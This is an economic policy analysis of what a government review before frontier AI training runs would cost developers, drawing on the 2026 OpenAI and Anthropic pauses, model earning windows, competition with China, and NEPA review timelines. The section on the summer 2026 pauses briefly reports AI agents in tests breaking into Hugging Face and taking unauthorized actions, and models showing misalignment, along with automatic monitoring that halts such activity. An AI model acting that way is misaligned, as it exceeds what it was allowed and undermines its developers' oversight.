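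Uncertainty about the approval date may do the most harm. Two holds with the same average length could have quite different costs. If a regulator promises an answer on day 90, the developer can plan nearly three months of work. If the answer might come on any day between day 20 and day 160, the developer will accept only jobs it can stop quickly. Some experiments qualify because their software can save its progress and resume elsewhere, but a three-month customer contract does not.

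### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two developers stopped some of their own training in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was the first to pause, announcing in August that it was halting some model work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). The company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intended goals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports a two-week pause and links it to a different problem, a test in which several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that break-in, so OpenAI seems to have had more than one reason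 to pause.

The pause applied to reinforcement learning. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and that pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Nobody has time to find other work for the chips during such a stop, so r is close to zero, but the stop may last only hours.

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had done something similar. After its agents took unauthorized actions in security tests, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own evaluations. For several weeks, it also stopped training in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practices tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most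 of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

Neither company appears to have said how much computing the paused work had been using, or what the chips did in the meantime, so we can only infer r from what the companies left running. The narrow scope of both pauses suggests that r was high. Anthropic stopped only certain environments, so it could have run safer ones on the same chips, and both companies kept serving customers.

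Anthropic did disclose that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security, and paused the development of new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. This counts against assuming a large r, because pretraining researchers are among the people who would otherwise have thought up experiments for spare chips. A government review could have a milder version of the same effect if it kept researchers busy answering officials' questions.

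Those criteria also meant that nobody could be sure when a team would return. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing AI development is about companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not about a fixed delay. That is sensible as safety policy, but it makes the waiting chips harder to use, for the reason given above. A regulator that approved runs only when satisfied would create the same difficulty.

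### Anthropic's six-week delay

The closest real case to a pre-training hold is the delay Anthropic imposed on itself in November, which had already begun when Lotz reported it on November 30. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

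Unlike the summer pauses, this one applies to pretraining, as a government review normally would. It is also about as long as a quick review might be. On the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, six weeks would have cost about $237 million with the chips idle and about $24 million with r at 0.9.

Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed which of those figures is closer to the truth. It has not said how many chips it had set aside for the run, whether they were already installed, or what they are doing until January. Its other research continued, and in the previous quarter it was short enough of computing power to pay a premium for more. It is therefore unlikely to have left a large cluster switched off.

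Anthropic also had advantages that an applicant to a government agency would lack. It chose when the delay would start, could line up other work beforehand, and can decide for itself when its standard has been met. "At least" leaves the end date open, but the people who will set it work at the same company as the people scheduling the chips. Whatever r Anthropic achieved is probably close to the highest a developer could manage during a government review.

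Some readers doubted that the delay cost anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the next weeks post-training them, "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause." Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious enough for someone inside to blow the whistle. That is some reassurance against outright deception, but a company could also sincerely postpone a run that was not quite ready anyway.

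If Anthropic's data and code would not have been ready until late December, the six-week delay held up training for only a week or two. That would be good evidence that a well-timed delay can cost little, but much weaker evidence about a delay that starts when the plan is finished and the cluster is empty.

### Cheap delays and effective delays

If the chips move smoothly to other research, a hold costs the developer little, but it may also do little to slow the development of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay. Lifland attributes the small effect to Anthropic continuing its other research and development, and adds that the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

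Developers use some computing to train a model and some to find better methods, and those better methods can make up for much of a delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats a model's capability as depending on its training computation multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. It estimates that experiments improve the algorithms by a factor of about 3.5 per year, or around 15 percent in six weeks. A run that starts six weeks late could then reach the planned capability with about 13 percent less computation. If the run was going to take three months, that saves 12 of the 42 lost days.

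This still leaves the model about a month late, much more than two or three days. The most likely explanation for the remaining difference is that the AI Futures Project is forecasting when dangerous capabilities arrive, which may be with a later model. A late start for one run need not delay every run after it, particularly if developers use the waiting chips to speed up experiments. So two to three days is not a good estimate of how late a developer's product would be.

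Lifland compares the delay with another measure Anthropic adopted, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept this up throughout a period of rapidly accelerating progress, the group predicts that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the wait would apply to every new model and the pretraining delay happened only once. Lifland also describes the group's related estimates for a longer wait of 60 to 90 days as highly uncertain. Still, the group predicts a larger effect from the 14-day wait, even though it leaves every chip available for use, because it keeps the newest model from speeding up the research.

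The main purpose of a pre-training review is to find and stop unacceptable runs, and a review that did so would be worth having even if it never slowed an acceptable one. But supporters who also want a review to slow the whole field can't assume that it will, and they can't count the full value of the cluster as the cost of slowing it.

Larsen and Dean, two other members of the AI Futures Project, propose slowing AI development by changing what the chips do. Under their plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would first log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Companies would then move computing away from capabilities research, which includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve them and generating data for them.

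| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The last 1 or 2 percent is customer use that feeds back into training. The idle share stays the same because it is spare chips, chips under repair and new equipment not yet in use, which a company has with or without a review. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

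The proposal shows that slowing AI research need not leave chips idle. A chip that moves from training to serving customers can earn back most of its cost while contributing much less to the next model. But the invented company would have to serve customers with 2.7 times as much computing as before, and if all its competitors did the same, prices would probably fall. If only one cluster were held, the market would have to absorb far less computing, so r should be higher for a single developer awaiting review than for a whole industry reallocating at once.

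A regulator could borrow the idea and forbid capabilities work on waiting chips, but it would then have to define that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that any boundary will be fuzzy, and prefer to count some harmless work as capabilities research rather than let real capabilities research escape. They would worry little about activities that use hardly any computing. The rule would be somewhat easier to enforce than most rules on research, because computing is, according to Anthropic, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But it would take away the backlog of experiments, the most flexible work a developer has for waiting chips. Safety research could use only some of the chips,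 so r would depend mostly on how many more customers the developer could serve at short notice.

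## What does a developer lose when its next model is late?

Releasing its next model a month late might cost a company of Anthropic's size about $440 million, or nearly $15 million a day, even if it keeps every waiting chip busy. That is more than twice the rent on 100,000 idle H100s over the same period. The estimate is much less certain than the rent, because it depends on what competitors do in the meantime and how many customers care about the delay.

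### The earning window

Dean Ball, an architect of the Trump administration's AI strategy, argued in June 2026 that developers earn back a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its broad release (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, he wrote, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". Ball was writing about government limits on releasing finished models, not about permission to train. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that by mid-July he was working at OpenAI, which would benefit from fewer delays.

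Prices support the basic idea. The business school IMD describes last year's AI capability as close to free and this year's as still expensive. In June, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its new Fable 5, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, at $0.28.

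Ball's argument can be written as a formula:

L(T) ≈ Π × T / W, as long as T is no longer than W

W is the length of the earning window in days, from when the model would have come out to when a rival matches it. Π is the extra profit the developer would make over the whole window by selling the new model instead of continuing to sell its old one. T is the length of the hold in days. The formula assumes that rivals don't wait, that the extra profit comes in evenly, and that a late start has no effect after the window closes. If the hold is as long as the window, the developer loses all of Π.

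With W = 120 and T = 30, the developer loses a quarter of the extra profit, or about 6 percent for each week.

To estimate this loss in dollars, we need a value for Π. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which is about $185 million a day, or $22.2 billion over 120 days. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*), but most of those customers would presumably have kept paying for an older model if they had to. We assume that 20 percent of revenue depends on having the new model, which is a guess, and that 40 percent of this is profit after paying for the computing that serves it, based on the gross margin of about 40 percent that Anthropic projected in December 2025.

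| Share of revenue that depends on the new model | Extra profit over 120 days | Loss from a 30-day hold | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $110 million | $3.7 million |
| 20% | $1.8 billion | $440 million | $14.8 million |
| 50% | $4.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $37 million |

The share in the first column matters most, and no developer publishes it. The length of the window, W, matters less than Ball's argument suggests. If the new model brings in the same extra profit each day, doubling W also doubles Π, and a 30-day hold costs the same as before. W becomes important when the hold uses up most of the window, or when the developer has to recover a fixed sum before the window closes.

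The loss also depends on the margin. If the developer has already paid for the chips that would have served the new model and can't use them for anything else, it loses the revenue without saving the computing cost, and the middle row would be $37 million a day.

Assuming an even flow of profit probably understates the loss. If the extra profit is highest on the first day and falls steadily to zero over 120 days as rivals close in, a 30-day hold removes the most profitable 30 days, and the developer loses 1 − (90/120)², or 44 percent, of the total. The loss is also 44 percent if sales start at zero and climb steadily until a rival matches the model, because the hold then removes the most profitable days at the end.

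OpenAI's GPT-5 has the best-documented period as a flagship model, which lasted 127 days, from August to December 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue and $2 billion in gross profit during that time. If a 30-day hold had delayed GPT-5's release but not its replacement, OpenAI would have lost at most 30/127 of that gross profit, or about $470 million. The loss would have been smaller than this because the $2 billion covers everything OpenAI sold, including older models.

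OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, and the window was too short to repay even that. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes a more optimistic illustration from Amodei, in which a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. It attracted customers and investors, and much of the research behind it will help with later models. Those benefits remain when a rival catches up, so the window matters less than Ball implies.

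### How long does a lead last?

First place on a benchmark can last three weeks or less. On October 28, 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, while only selected users had access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and by November 18 Artificial Analysis had ranked it first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

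Customers are unlikely to change suppliers each time the ranking changes, so the earning window should be longer than a model's stay at the top. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives a longer estimate, with benchmark leads having a half-life of six to twelve months. A window of 120 days is a reasonable middle assumption when the rival is another American developer.

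Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a new closed model stays ahead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is an upper limit and so is consistent with Raschka's three months.

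When a cheap model matches the best model of a few months earlier, the older model doesn't lose all its customers at once. The investor Tunguz found that in July 2026 the median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15 percent less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90 percent less. Chizhik reports Ball's own objection that the top Chinese model of that month uses so many tokens that a finished task may not be cheap. Contrary Research estimates that roughly 95 percent of business use still runs on frontier models. A developer's lead therefore probably shrinks gradually, and later in revenue than in benchmark scores.

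### One developer held, or all of them

So far the rivals have carried on as usual while one developer waits. A review that applied to every large run would hold them up too. If R is the number of days by which the same rule delays the rival that would have ended the window, then

L ≈ Π × (T − R) / W

If only one developer is held, R is zero. If both wait 30 days, R equals T and the only loss comes from receiving the money a month later, which is about $15 million on $1.8 billion of extra profit at 10 percent a year. This is why Amodei prefers a coordinated slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on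 its own. Anthropic's six-week delay a month later suggests that it will accept at least a small competitive loss.

Developers under the same rule can still face holds of different lengths. If officials clear one developer's application in 30 days and a rival's in 90, the rival falls 60 days further behind, which is half of a 120-day window. Competition between developers depends more on whether reviews take about as long for everyone than on how fast they are on average.

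A common hold also favors the company that has the best model when the hold takes effect, since it can sell that model for longer. The developer that was about to overtake it loses the most. If the review comes before training, this effect would take months to appear, because models already in training would still come out on schedule.

Delays from repeated holds could add up. Suppose a developer starts a new frontier run every six months and each is held for 30 days. If the developer can prepare the next run while the current one waits, every model is about 30 days late. If it has to learn from each run before starting the next, the fourth model could be 120 days late. In that case, a hold that applied equally to all American developers would not change their ranking against each other, but it would delay the most advanced American models by more each year.

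### The argument about China

An American review would not bind Chinese developers, so R is zero for them even when every American company waits. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less-regulated regions innovate and scale faster. A 90-day hold on all American developers could use up all of a three-month lead over Chinese developers, or a quarter of a one-year lead.

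Customers outside the United States may also leave because of the risk of interruption, whether or not the lead shrinks. After the government's action against Anthropic in June, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries. The analyst said that China has such models but Europe has no real equivalent.

However, followers depend on leaders for some of their progress. Epoch AI says a lab with less computing power can close the gap by improving its own algorithms and data faster than the leader does, copying the leader's innovations, or training on the output of the leader's models. Only the first gives it a chance to overtake. If American models come out 90 days later, Chinese developers have less to copy in the meantime, so the gap should narrow by less than 90 days.

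How much less is uncertain. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder for Chinese companies to train on their models' outputs, and that the Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If so, the American lead would be longer, but Chinese progress would also depend less on American releases and would slow less during a hold.

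Security could matter more than a few weeks of training time. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the run without having to train the model itself. Amodei said that protecting the weights better was a main reason for Anthropic's delay. If a hold gives a developer time to prevent a theft, it could preserve more of the developer's lead than it loses.

A single 30-day hold would use up at most a third of the lead, even if the lead is only three months. A one-year hold would use up the whole lead on any of these estimates, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Supporters of a review that long therefore need an international agreement or a very good reason to think those developers can't overtake.

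### The withdrawal of June 2026

No government has delayed a frontier training run long enough for anyone to measure the loss. The closest case involved two models that were already on sale. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access to the two models returned the next day, after almost 19 days.

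Anthropic has not disclosed what this cost. Its prospectus describes the June restrictions as the sort of event that could do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in a passage about an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

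The withdrawal's effect on revenue is unclear from the quarterly figures. Revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter, which includes nearly all of the withdrawal, and by 47 percent in the third. The withdrawal may have contributed to the slower growth, since some customers who left in June may have stayed away from July onward. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to the competition. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's rules for keeping Fable customers' data put people off. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

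A loss of the expected size would be hard to see in a quarter when revenue more than doubled. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If 20 percent of that had depended on the two models, 18 days without them would have cost about $460 million in revenue, or 4 percent of the quarter's total. The actual loss was probably smaller, because customers had had only three days to start relying on the new models.

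FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its forecasts from before and after the order. Its median forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, largely because Claude Code, the company's fast-growing coding product, ran on models the order didn't cover. The pessimistic end of its forecast for Anthropic's stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgments rather than measured effects, but they are consistent with Anthropic pricing its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast.

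The GPT-5.6 release provides even less evidence about losses in dollars. OpenAI limited the model's first release at the government's request and does not appear to have published an estimate of the lost sales. A limited release should cost less than a full withdrawal because approved customers can still pay, but Anthropic's sales suggest the saving could be modest. Its five largest customers brought in only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, so a developer with similar customers would need many more than five approved to keep most of its sales.

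Both cases are mostly worse for the developer than a hold before training. The developer has already paid for the run, and the finished model becomes less competitive every day it waits. A withdrawal also breaks products that customers have built on the model and gives them reason to worry about the next one. During a pre-training hold, customers notice only that a new model hasn't arrived, and they may not have known when to expect it. The developer also hasn't yet spent the money for the run and can still change its plans. But once the model is trained, no training cluster sits idle, and the developer can use the model for its own research unless the government also restricts internal use.

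### Do the customers come back?

The formula counts only losses during the window. If customers who leave during a hold stay with a competitor, the total loss is much larger. In the 20 percent example, the developer loses $14.8 million a day. If a tenth of that lost business stayed away for a year after the hold, the developer would lose another $540 million, more than it lost during the 30-day hold itself.

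Some evidence suggests that customers will switch. In April 2026, OpenAI was courting developers frustrated with Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). In June, one company's chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A programmer who can move software to another company's model with a small change can also switch back, so a company can easily lose this kind of customer for a month but can also recover them fairly easily.

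Large companies are less likely to switch. PitchBook says that Claude Code receives 54 percent of business spending on AI coding, and that customers have built it so deeply into their software testing and compliance systems that they won't leave it for a better rival model. According to Sacra, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. This doesn't prove loyalty, since the market was growing so fast that those customers may have increased their spending with OpenAI as well. But Anthropic's revenue still rose by nearly half in the third quarter, when many users apparently thought its models had gotten worse.

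A month's delay could cost a smaller developer more, relative to its revenue, than it would cost one that already has large customers. If Anthropic's next model is a month late, most of its large customers will probably wait. A smaller developer that needs an impressive model to persuade those customers to leave Anthropic may miss a round of multi-year contracts.

### Does a late run produce a better model?

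A developer can use some of the wait to improve the run. At Whitfill and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, a 30-day wait would let a planned 90-day run reach the same capability in about 81 days, so the model would be about 21 days late instead of 30. In the 20 percent example, the loss falls from about $440 million to $310 million.

The developer could instead run for the full 90 days and release a better model. If rivals' algorithms improve at the same rate and the compute in their training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, they would need about 13 extra days to match that improvement. The window would then end later too, leaving a net loss of about 17 days.

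Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer that started on time could have added some of the same improvements during post-training, and finding them takes researchers and spare chips. Still, the improvements can make up for some of the time a late run loses. A finished model waiting for permission to launch has less to gain, although its developer can keep post-training it.

Newer chips help much less, because a new generation will rarely arrive during a 30-day hold. If a hold lasted a year, replacing 100,000 H100s with B200s would shorten a run of 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to 13. The developer would save 16 days after waiting 365, and the new chips would cost about $6 billion.

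## How long do NEPA reviews take, and did the 2023 deadlines shorten them?

The most thorough environmental reviews that US agencies finished under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Congress set a two-year limit on these reviews in 2023, but most of the drop came earlier, and the government has not yet published the figures needed to tell whether the limit works. NEPA review times can help to estimate T, the length of a hold, but the best-known figures measure different things.

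### What NEPA requires

Congress passed NEPA in 1969. It applies to major federal actions, which include the government's own projects and its decisions to permit, license or fund projects by others. For example, a company needs the government's permission to build a solar farm on federal land, so an agency must study the farm's environmental effects before deciding whether to grant it.

NEPA does not tell the agency what to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under NEPA, an agency can find that a mine will badly damage a river and still approve the mine, though other laws may forbid that. Belfield's proposed review of training runs would go further by letting the regulator refuse a run.

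Most actions get very little review. Each agency keeps a list of categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment, such as routine maintenance. If an action isn't on the list and the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know whether there will be one, it prepares an environmental assessment (EA). The EA ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), which is a longer, full review. An agency must prepare an EIS when it can reasonably foresee significant effects.

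The Congressional Research Service estimates that at least 95 percent of actions subject to NEPA fall under categorical exclusions, about 4 percent get an environmental assessment (EA), and 1 percent or less get an environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS share is probably well below 1 percent. Agencies take more than 100,000 such actions a year but finished only about 500 EISs from 2019 through 2024, not counting supplements and EISs adopted from other agencies.

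Nobody has government-wide figures for how long environmental assessments (EAs) take. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives an average of 9.6 months for EAs that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023. This average is probably too low for EAs in general because it excludes those still unfinished at the end of 2023.

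An agency announces an EIS in a notice of intent, writes a draft, collects comments on it, publishes the final EIS and then issues a record of decision stating what the agency will do. For EISs completed between 2010 and 2018, agencies took an average of two years and eight months to get from the notice to the draft, another year and five months to publish the final EIS, and another five months to issue the decision.

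### Why 4.5 years and 2.2 years can both be right

People who want to change NEPA often quote an average review time of 4.5 years. That figure comes from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. It covers 1,276 environmental impact statements (EISs), measured from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The council's 2025 report leads with medians and measures only to the final EIS. The median was 2.4 years for EISs finished in 2021–2024 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024.

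A comparison of 4.5 with 2.4 suggests that reviews became almost twice as fast. On any single measure, the improvement is much smaller.

| Measure | EISs from 2010–2018 | EISs from 2021–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, notice of intent to record of decision | 4.5 years | 3.8 years | −16% |
| Median, notice of intent to record of decision | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | −29% |
| Median, notice of intent to final EIS | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | −25% |

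The 4.5-year and 2.4-year figures differ by 2.1 years. Switching from the mean to the median accounts for 1 year of that difference, and ending the measurement at the final environmental impact statement accounts for 0.3 years. Shorter reviews account for only the remaining 0.8 years.

The mean is higher than the median because a few reviews take extremely long. If five reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years, the median is 2 years but the mean is 4. Two of the EISs from 2010–2018 took 21 and 25 years.

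The median represents a typical EIS better than the mean does, as the Council on Environmental Quality argues. The mean also matters to anyone who pays for each day of waiting, because the total bill for many reviews depends on the total number of days. The spread matters too, since a quarter of the EISs from 2010–2018 took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than 6.0. An applicant who planned for the median of 3.5 years had about a one in four chance of waiting at least two and a half years longer.

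Politics may have influenced which figure each report put first. The 2020 report appeared while the first Trump administration was preparing to narrow NEPA's regulations, and it led with the 4.5-year mean, although it also gave the median. The 2025 report appeared a week before Biden left office and led with the median, which was improving.

Review times also differ widely by agency. Between 2010 and 2018, the mean was 7.4 years for the Federal Highway Administration's 124 EISs, 3.6 years for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 40, and 2.7 years for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 34. The government-wide median could therefore fall because highway projects made up a smaller share of EISs, even if no agency worked faster. The 2025 report doesn't separate the effect of a changing project mix from that of faster reviews.

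### What the clock includes

Neither report subtracts the time when nobody was working on the review. Agencies don't consistently announce when they suspend an EIS, so the Council on Environmental Quality had no reliable way to adjust for pauses. A review can pause because the applicant changes its plans, funding runs out, another agency is slow or the public objects.

In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality sent Congress a list of overdue EAs that shows why some were late. Five apartment projects missed a one-year deadline at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, although the department's active review took no more than five to seven months in each case. Applicants spent the rest of the time, between six and eight and a half months, preparing their final applications. An agency that funds health clinics and similar projects had nine late EAs, and for all of them it was waiting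 for documents or a reply from the funding recipient. The Air Force found unmapped wetlands on its building site, and the Coast Guard redesigned its repairs to a station when the EA was almost finished.

The time agencies spend on other laws also counts toward the deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* calls NEPA an umbrella statute because agencies often handle other environmental requirements alongside it. Many of the overdue environmental assessments were waiting for consultations about endangered species or for states to certify that a project met their water-quality standards. If Congress repealed NEPA, the applicants would still need most of those approvals.

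In other ways, the published timelines understate how long reviews take. Some agencies do a lot of work before they publish a notice of intent, including gathering environmental data and requiring studies from the applicant, and the timelines don't count it. They also leave out lawsuits after the decision and the supplements that agencies sometimes have to write when circumstances change.

The median review time of 2.2 years shouldn't be used directly as the length of a hold, because an applicant that is still redesigning its building isn't ready to start. An AI developer with a cluster installed and its data prepared would have fewer reasons of its own to pause, so more of the review time would count as a hold.

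### Does NEPA itself delay projects?

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delays. The center supports strong regulation, but its article reviews more than 40 studies and reports. One, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, found that causes outside the NEPA process accounted for delays 68 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the agency. Another, by Struthers and colleagues in 2023, used more than ten years of Forest Service data and found that environmental assessments and environmental impact statements took up about a fifth of the total time the agency planned for carrying out its projects.

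The Center for Progressive Reform blames most delay within reviews on small budgets and poor coordination between agencies. This is a good argument for hiring more staff, but a weaker defense against the charge that NEPA delays projects. In the list of overdue EAs, the Forest Service repeatedly cited "a lack of capacity, heavy workloads, and turnover". It would make little difference to an applicant whether the statute or the staffing caused the delay, because the applicant is waiting for a review that the law requires and the agency can't finish.

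The Forest Service figure may also apply poorly to private companies. Many of the agency's reviews cover its own work, such as thinning forests to reduce fire risk, which has to wait for funding and the right season as well as the review. For a company that already has its money and equipment, a review could account for much more than a fifth of the wait.

Critics of NEPA emphasize lawsuits. At a July 2025 House hearing, recorded in the Carbon Capture Coalition's *Permitting Purgatory* (2025), one speaker complained that courts permanently halt many projects and that some sponsors give up after endless reviews and appeals. The best figures come from two research groups' work, summarized in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Resources for the Future found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the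 wind projects that completed an EIS. The challenged projects took 53 months to begin operating, compared with 38 months for the others. The Breakthrough Institute studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the lawsuits delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

Both numbers probably overstate how much time a lawsuit adds to a typical project. Opponents are more likely to sue over large or controversial projects, which might have taken longer anyway, so the lawsuits may not explain all of the 15-month difference. The 3.9-year figure excludes cases that ended before reaching an appeals court.

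Fewer than 1 percent of all federal actions subject to NEPA end up in court, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly all of those actions are small and fall under categorical exclusions, whereas half of the wind projects with an EIS drew lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit also affects reviews that nobody challenges. The median final EIS is 447 pages long, while some early ones had fewer than ten. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the risk of litigation a key reason they became so long.

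NEPA probably adds years to a small number of large, contested projects and little time to most others. A frontier training run would be more like the first group, because it would be large, expensive and controversial.

### The deadlines Congress set in 2023

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023 through the Fiscal Responsibility Act. A new section 107 gives agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS) and one year to finish an environmental assessment (EA). An EIS can have at most 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and an EA at most 75, not counting citations and appendices. Applicants may also write the documents themselves, as long as the agency independently reviews the content and takes responsibility for it (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2023).

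The deadline runs from the earliest of three events: the agency determines that the project needs an environmental review document, tells the applicant that its application for a right-of-way (permission to cross or use land) is complete, or publishes a notice of intent. The agency has much control over when each happens. It can ask for more information before it calls an application complete, or do much of its research before publishing the notice. A deadline can therefore shorten the official review without giving the applicant an answer sooner.

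An agency that can't meet its deadline may set a new one. It has to consult the applicant but doesn't need the applicant's agreement. The law allows only as much extra time as the agency needs to finish the document, but it is hard for an outsider to dispute how much that is. Some extensions came after the deadline had passed. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers was supposed to finish an environmental assessment for a recycling pier by July 31, 2024. That November, it extended the deadline to July 2025 so that the applicant could get a water-quality certificate.

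If an agency misses its deadline, the applicant can go to court. The judge must then set a schedule for the agency, normally with a new deadline no more than 90 days away. The project does not get automatic approval when the deadline passes.

Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, was one of the first companies to ask a federal court to enforce the two-year limit. It filed its request in February 2024. In August the court ruled that the claim was premature, because the agency might still meet the deadline or extend it. The court also thought the delay was unlikely to cause the company substantial immediate economic harm. The agency finished the EIS in June 2025, and the court dismissed the case. If other courts follow this reasoning, applicants will be able to sue only after an agency has missed its deadline, even when a delay is clearly coming.

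### Have agencies met the deadlines?

Of the EISs that agencies completed from 2021 through 2024, 39 percent took two years or less. This is the most quoted figure on compliance, but many of those EISs began years before there was a deadline. C3 News Magazine mistakenly presented the figure as the share of EISs completed since the 2023 Act that met its deadline.

The yearly figures don't show an obvious effect either.

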